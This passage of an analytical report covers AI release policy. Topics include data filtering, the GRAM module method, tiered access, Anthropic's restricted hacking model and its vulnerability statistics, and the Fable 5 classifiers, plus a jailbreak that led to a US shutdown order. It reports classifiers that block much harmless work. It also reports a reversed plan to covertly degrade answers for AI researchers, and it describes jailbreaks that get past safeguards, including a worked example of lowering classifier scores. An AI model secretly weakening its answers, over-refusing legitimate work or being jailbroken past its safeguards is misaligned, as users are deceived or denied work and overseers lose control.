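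OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several collections of biological text. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those collections. One likely explanation is that half of a large collection still teaches a model most of what the whole would. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a lot, but companies often don't publish them. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the large labs "could absolutely do this", but are too secretive for anyone to know whether they do.

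Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Much of biology consists of specific findings that a model has to read somewhere. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, and a model that can't recognise a flaw in software can't repair it either. Filtering has also failed to stop models from producing abusive text, which takes no special knowledge.

### Knowledge that a developer can remove

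A filtered model lacks the same knowledge whether its user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAM to get both models from one training run. They developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

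GRAM adds a small separate module to a model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the developer often stops the rest of the model from learning from it, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then keep the module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules kept or deleted.

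The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, using four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, and the model remained nearly as good at everything else. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels, as is common with real data. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model performed only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as one 85 percent of the way through.

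For open weights, a company could publish the model without its dangerous modules and offer the complete version only to vetted users on its own computers. It would no longer have to choose between openness and trusted access. But the evidence is still far from what such a decision would need:

- The simulated attackers fine-tuned the models on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.
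- The largest model had 5 billion parameters, about 4 percent as many as the larger gpt-oss.
- As the models grew, removal worked better relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models still knew more about the removed subjects in absolute terms.
- The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

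Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. If hacking is one of them, deleting the module could leave the model still able to hack, or make it worse at programming.

### How small increases add up

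Until such methods work, companies have to decide whether to publish models that contain some dangerous knowledge. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with what was already available. This comparison makes sense for a single release but can cause problems when every company uses it.

Suppose each new model is allowed to be up to 5 percent more dangerous than the best existing open-weight model. Ten successive releases could then raise the danger by the 63 percent mentioned earlier. If four companies each released three such models a year, the danger could rise by 80 percent in a year, and each company could still truthfully say that none of its models had added more than 5 percent.

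The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally more capable than that model in biology. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, both of which were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These releases strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, although they did not make it any safer.

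A defender of the marginal standard can reply that the baseline rises whatever one company does. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could still have used Kimi K2, while researchers and small businesses would have lost a useful American model. This is a good reason for OpenAI not to act as if its decision alone determined the risk. But Moonshot AI could say the same about gpt-oss, and companies could then keep using each other's releases to help justify their own. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it gave up its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

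The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judge each increase in risk against it. Wallace and colleagues likewise warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High level served as such a limit for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines gave no equivalent for Inkling, although it also considered whether the model would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Once someone publishes a model above the limit, a company that looks only at marginal risk could publish an equally dangerous one, while a company with a fixed limit would have to withhold its own.

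Marginal risk doesn't have to rise with every release. If laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA more strictly, or software companies fix flaws faster, the same model becomes less dangerous. A fixed limit on harm would therefore allow more capable open-weight models over time, if defences improved first.

### Matching openness to the evidence

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls for common standards to replace each company's private judgment. It proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive records. Others could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled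 environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and most of the world would have no access to them.

The proposal deals with compounding better than the marginal standard does, because a competitor's release wouldn't automatically make the next one acceptable. It also gives researchers more than an API would. The weakest part is the restricted download, because a single leak like the first LLaMA's would make a model above the danger threshold permanently available to everyone. Sandboxes are safer for such models, though researchers would depend on the provider to keep them running.

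Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. They acknowledge that these institutes have different priorities and that agreeing on formal international standards is slow. In a statement published by Anthropic, the company's Dario Amodei has since called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Somebody would still have to decide which test results rule out a release. And if only the most careful companies accepted the tiers, people could still download any models the other companies published.

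## Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to chosen defenders

Özcan and colleagues had proposed restricting some dangerous models to people with verified credentials. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it considered too good at hacking for general sale. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The model soon found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

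### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

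After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to exploit it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reprints a comparison that Anthropic made using flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A model that can both find and exploit flaws is much more useful to people who couldn't do either themselves.

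Anthropic had no safeguard that would reliably stop people from misusing the model while letting defenders work, since both groups make much the same requests. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore only delay the threat, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use that time.

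### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners at the launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The input price was about eight times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers maintain much of it.

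Anthropic began admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't name the new members, but CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, citing sources, that the technology companies Netskope and Rubrik were among them.

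Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company has since published detailed requirements for its most trusted customers, a group that Glasswing's members joined in October. These customers must have logins that resist phishing, company-controlled devices with malware protection, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. The rules make sense for a tool that a thief could use to attack hospitals, but they favor organizations that already have a good security department.

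### From suspected flaws to repaired ones

Anthropic itself used its models to scan open-source software, and it publishes running totals for this work. Normally, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a suspected flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The software's maintainers then have to design and release a repair, known as a patch. Some maintainers ask for the findings straight away, without the outside check.

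The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied that month's totals to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
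| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (of the same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In the cases people checked, the model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about how serious it was. Of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers agreed with that rating for 1,094.

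The biggest losses come at the stages that need people. Between May and November, maintainers patched 532 flaws while the number of reports grew by 3,491. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some unannounced patches.

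Open-source maintainers were struggling with AI-written reports before Anthropic began sending them its own. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described how these reports, many of them too vague to use, were filling volunteers' inboxes. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, so a model that finds flaws faster doesn't necessarily lead to faster repairs.

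Companies with paid staff do better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a separate product that then ran on a publicly available Claude model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported at a rate of about three a day. Anthropic says the difference is largely because the businesses were fixing their own code.

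Glasswing's partners probably account for most of the programme's benefit, but they publish much less. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), they verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, compared with about 5,500 verified through Anthropic's open-source work by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic based the partners' figure on a survey that only some of them answered, and it expects the full impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be far too high if the partners who answered were the ones with the most to report. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have repaired.

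### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's claims against public records since April. In September, he counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Two months later, he found only 15 more, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 suspected flaws since then (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

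His total of 217 is about a third of the 629 patches that Anthropic reports for the same date. The ledger gives a flaw's details only after the maintainer has had time to repair it, which may explain the gap. Either number supports his main point that repairs are far behind discoveries.

Garrity also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws more than once. That is a good reason to distrust its totals of suspected flaws. Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but it is little evidence of that.

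His criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of the findings its reviewers checked were real, but this includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainer won't fix because they don't matter in practice. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November, rejecting 19 and rating six as low severity. One project isn't a fair sample, but a maintainer who has to reject more than half of the reports he assesses is doing work that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have done.

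Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic, and he doubts that the model is as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. The low number is weak evidence for his view, because it could also be the result of defenders finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them. A comparison with equally serious flaws found by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

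### What a head start is worth

A head start helps only to the extent that people fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Maintainers of open-source software patched about 100 of the flaws Anthropic reported each month between May and November. At that rate, they would patch about 900 in nine months, whether the model had found 5,000 flaws or 50,000. Doubling the repairs would double the benefit, but finding more flaws helps only if some are worse and can be repaired first.

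Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the patch, but a hospital that hasn't installed it is still exposed. Attackers can study a public patch to work out what the flaw was, and a model like Mythos Preview makes that quicker, leaving less time to install the patch.

Anthropic and its reviewers hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, and those details could be stolen and used to break into it. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash in its ledger. The hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later what Anthropic knew and when. This makes the company more accountable, but it doesn't protect the details from theft.

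Anthropic recognised the bottleneck in May and shifted some of its effort towards repairs. Partners began to use the model to write patches, and in August Anthropic promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security. But most of its support has been credits for using its models, and its cash donations at the launch were worth 4 percent as much as the credits. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and don't directly pay anyone to review a patch.

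Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a different remedy in October. Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws, so it offered to scan projects for free and send maintainers the results without human review. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have more checking to do. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. These projects can make the best use of it, but others need more help.

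### How three labs choose their defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The programme started with automated identity checks and later added levels of access for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The expanded programme was meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, SecurityBrief US reports. Users at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for defensive work and that refused fewer requests.

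Google limited its first models of this kind to a narrower group. In July it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither a price nor its selection criteria. Its Fairwind Program followed in September. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members may use the model to analyse malware and simulate attacks, but they must restrict it to their internal security teams and track who uses it.

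On 30 September Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time, and gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also volunteered early access to the US government. But *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that everyone could use the model from 13 October.

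Anthropic had by then replaced its single list of partners with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains in detail.

| | Anthropic, since October 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Google's early release of Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals and organisations for defensive work, but only organisations for simulated attacks | Individuals and teams that verify who they are and what they do | A small, vetted group of cybersecurity partners |
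| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | OpenAI, partly through automated checks | Google |
| What members get | Fewer blocks on Anthropic's best models, depending on the tier | Fewer refusals, and a specialised model at the top levels | The model 13 days before everyone else |

OpenAI's members get fewer restrictions than the public, while the first users of Argon mainly got it sooner than the public. Mythos Preview's first users got a model that Anthropic had no plans to sell to the public.

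Argon's testers got the model only thirteen days before the public did. Anthropic found that a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so many of the flaws that Argon's testers found on the first day would still have been unpatched when the public got the model. The delay may have been more useful for testing Argon's safeguards. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

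Anthropic has published a test of what its access tiers unlock, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a set of 50 hacking tasks. For ordinary customers, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks at the first request. In the lowest tier, which is for defenders, they blocked 46. In the middle tier, which is for companies that attack their own or their clients' systems to test them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

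Safety in the middle tier therefore depends almost entirely on admitting the right people and watching what they do. Applicants must show, for example, professional accreditation or recognised certificates, and members without an exemption must let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring. Anthropic also limits how long access keys work, initially to seven days. That limit would have shortened the attack Anthropic reported earlier in 2026, in which someone used a customer's stolen key for about three weeks.

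### Is it fair for a lab to choose?

Several of the launch partners sell security products, and they got a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. The usual defence is that the biggest suppliers' software runs on everyone else's computers, so repairing it protects the most people per partner. This justifies giving Microsoft or the Linux Foundation priority, but it is a weaker argument for a security company whose main advantage is being able to sell something nobody else has.

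Anthropic reduced this advantage in August by putting Claude Mythos 5, the successor model, into Claude Security for its enterprise customers. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. The arrangement is a good example of what Shevlane calls structured access. Small businesses without an enterprise contract still had to wait for other suppliers to build the model into their products.

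The delay was harder on small maintainers and organisations in poorer countries. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted only about 200. It spoke of expanding to more countries, but without a list of members, outsiders can't tell whether the first 15 or so countries included any poor ones. In October it opened the lowest tier to individual maintainers and researchers with a paid plan and government identification, and it aims to answer them within two days. This removes much of the objection for people who can pay and prove their identity.

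Google funds people as well as models. Its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes $36 million for 35 clinics that have given free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities. This help suits an understaffed hospital better than access to a model would, but it doesn't reach hospitals abroad.

**A private company decides who gets access.** Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Unless it gives such a model to everyone or no one, whoever controls it has to choose who gets it, but it doesn't have to choose alone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind, and such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. Anthropic has since published its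 own criteria, and it reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

Involving the US government makes the choice of who gets access more accountable to Americans but less accountable to everyone else. A foreign electric utility that wants the top tier now needs approval from a company and a government, and it has no say over either.

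Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the labs make money from abilities they describe as too dangerous to sell widely. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified, partly because independent maintainers were saying the same thing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had said that AI-written security reports suddenly became accurate about a month earlier. Willison also looked up OpenBSD's fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

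The UK AI Security Institute's tests are even better evidence. Mythos Preview was the first model the institute found could complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from beginning to end. A model can be both dangerous and good publicity, so Anthropic's motive doesn't settle whether the restriction was needed. But the publicity gives Anthropic a reason to announce discoveries rather than repairs, and its largest numbers are for discoveries.

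### Benefit without access

Altman wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Project Glasswing failed by that standard, since almost nobody could use the model. But counting users misses the benefit to everyone else. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, even if they have never heard of Claude, and poor people can share in this benefit because the update is free.

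People who use common, well-maintained software gain the most this way. A tax office that runs its own program gets nothing from repairs to Firefox and needs somebody to scan its code. Someone whose phone no longer receives updates gets nothing either, even if the manufacturer has repaired the flaw in newer phones. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until they are patched. To know how widely the benefit has spread, Anthropic would also have to estimate how many machines run the repaired software.

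People who benefit only indirectly also depend on the lab's choices. Anthropic decided which software to scan and whom to admit, and people it left out couldn't use the model to check whether their own systems were safe. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, joined OpenAI's scheme only after a break-in.

The restriction also kept scientists and small businesses from using Mythos Preview for harmless work. The model was general-purpose and unusually good at ordinary programming, but Anthropic withheld all its abilities because one was dangerous. A method such as GRAM might one day let a lab remove only the dangerous ability, if hacking turns out to be separable from programming. In June Anthropic tried to solve the problem with classifiers instead, releasing Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocked risky requests.

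## Claude Fable 5 and the US order that took it offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, though it had withheld the same kind of model in April. A small group of vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut off everyone, and Fable stayed offline until 1 July. In 2020 OpenAI had counted the power to withdraw a model as an advantage of keeping it on the provider's own computers, but in this case a government made the provider use that power against its wishes.

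### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in their safety classifiers, which cover four subjects in Fable 5. Anthropic sold both models at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

| Subject | What Anthropic feared | Exemptions planned at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws more cheaply | Members of Project Glasswing, through Mythos 5 |
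| Biology and chemistry | Well-funded groups could get help with dangerous research | A small number of vetted researchers |
| Distillation | Developers in authoritarian countries could copy Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards | None announced |
| Building leading AI models | Other developers could make dangerous systems sooner | None announced |

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. Businesses that use the API get a refusal and a reason by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They can choose an automatic handover instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then usually sends the rest of that conversation to the weaker model for about an hour, so one false alarm can lead to several worse answers. By the autumn Anthropic was also charging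 for refused requests about biology and AI development, to deter people who probe the safeguards on a large scale.

A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable before the launch and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it would catch attackers before they finished one. It began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers', for 30 days so that its staff could recognise attacks spread over many requests.

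### Why the classifiers blocked harmless work

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable's was much larger than any earlier model's.

An example with invented numbers shows what the margin achieves. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for danger. A request to find the flaws in a program scores 60, because either an attacker or the program's owner might make it, and a request to build a complete attack scores 95. If the classifier blocks everything above 80, the owner gets an answer. But a jailbreak that lowers any request's score by 30 points brings the attack down to 65, so the attacker gets an answer too. If the limit is 50, the jailbreak no longer works for the attack, though it still works for the flaw search, which now scores 30. The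 lower limit makes this jailbreak much less useful to attackers, but it also blocks every owner who asks without the jailbreak.

The classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Since abuse is rare, most of the people they interrupted were probably honest, and people in some professions were interrupted far more often than average. Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Anthropic had found, for example, that its new model could predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A gene therapy researcher who paid for Fable might therefore have received most answers from Opus.

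Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner. This was a reasonable trade for customers, since programmers and analysts got a better model and biologists still had Opus 4.8. It also suited Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. But the hurry had a worse effect on another safeguard.

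### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities and safety tests, originally said that people building leading AI models would be treated differently. Fable would answer them, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful. Its methods included altering the user's request and steering the model's internal workings, according to the passage reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's examples of restricted work were building the systems that train a large model and designing AI chips. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

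Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers were furious within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would pretend to be less capable when somebody needed AI for research on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic described the restriction more narrowly, but the biology classifier could have stopped an Alzheimer's researcher anyway.

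Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who had written about the GPT-2 dispute in 2019, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. He argued that the most advanced AI would still advance, but with more of the power in one company.

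The secrecy did more damage than one would expect from the figure of 0.03 percent. A user who gets deliberately weakened code may spend weeks looking for the mistake, when after a refusal they could have gone to another model. Users also couldn't tell when the safeguard was active, so any AI researcher who got a poor answer had reason to suspect it was the cause.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and produce very few false alarms, which let the company ship quickly. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it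 did for hacking and biology, and that users might see more false alarms while it improved the new version.

The restriction stayed in place, although Anthropic no longer hid it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction as well. In November, Anthropic still listed AI development as grounds for refusal in its instructions for developers and admitted that harmless machine learning work could trigger a refusal.

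### When a safety rule also keeps rivals out

Anthropic justified the restriction on AI development by citing the danger of "accelerating other AI developers" who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that danger was. The concern is serious, and critics have the same concern about Anthropic. The restriction isn't about misuse in the strict sense, since most people who train a competing model intend no harm.

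But Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and its developer instructions now give those commercial terms as the reason for the refusals. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz thinks a company can legitimately refuse to help its competitors, even if its motive is partly commercial. That is fair, as long as the company doesn't present the refusal purely as a sacrifice for safety.

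One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a company would want the rule if it had no competitors. Anthropic would still have reason to block hacking, because the victims are hospitals and banks. It would have less reason to block distillation, because a copy without safeguards is dangerous but also reduces Anthropic's sales.

Security teams and biologists can apply for exemptions from Anthropic's restrictions, but at launch Anthropic announced no exemption from its restriction on AI development, even for a university or company with safeguards as good as its own. If the aim were only to slow reckless developers, careful ones could apply too. Instead, the classifier sorts requests by subject, regardless of the sender's safety record. The restriction also doesn't apply to Anthropic, which uses Claude heavily to develop its next models. It therefore does much more to protect Anthropic's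 lead than the restriction on hacking does, whatever the company's main motive was. The safety argument would be easier to believe if an independent body granted exemptions.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Soon after the dispute over hidden safeguards ended, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable's hacking safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. The clearest accounts of what happened next are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Anthropic's own statements.

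| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's export-control order arrives |
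| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Jassy raised the jailbreak during a call about something else, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

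The government already distrusted Anthropic. The two had been in dispute since February over military uses of Claude. Officials then approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable's release, the National Security Agency had already been pushing for emergency export controls.

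The order required government approval before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreigner in California use a controlled technology counts as sending it abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this full shutdown and used export law because it had no direct way to take a model off the market. Officials had earlier tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which supports that view.

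The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the first warning was the 1 p.m. call, and that it came without details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

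### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. By the standard of marginal risk, what Amazon obtained from Fable added nothing to what attackers already had.

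Security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic showed it to her, and said the help it described was the kind any defender needs. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they didn't deny the models could find flaws and write working exploits, but pointed out that other models could too.

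A government official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because it has no abilities as dangerous behind its safeguards. Any gap in Fable's safeguards might give users access to abilities that Anthropic itself, two months earlier, had considered too dangerous to sell. A person familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

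Whether the order was justified therefore depends on what else the jailbreak could unlock. Amazon's demonstration doesn't settle this, because others might get more from the same method than its researchers did. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government's later actions support that claim, since officials reviewed the evidence with the company for two weeks and then accepted a repair aimed only at this method. If they had found a route to the most dangerous abilities, they would probably have demanded more.

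The government's alarm on 12 June was still understandable, because it had less evidence then. But Anthropic had good reason to resist an unexplained demand to withdraw a product within 90 minutes. It warned that no lab could release a new model if any narrow jailbreak could justify a recall, because no known safeguard stops all such jailbreaks.

### What changed before Fable came back

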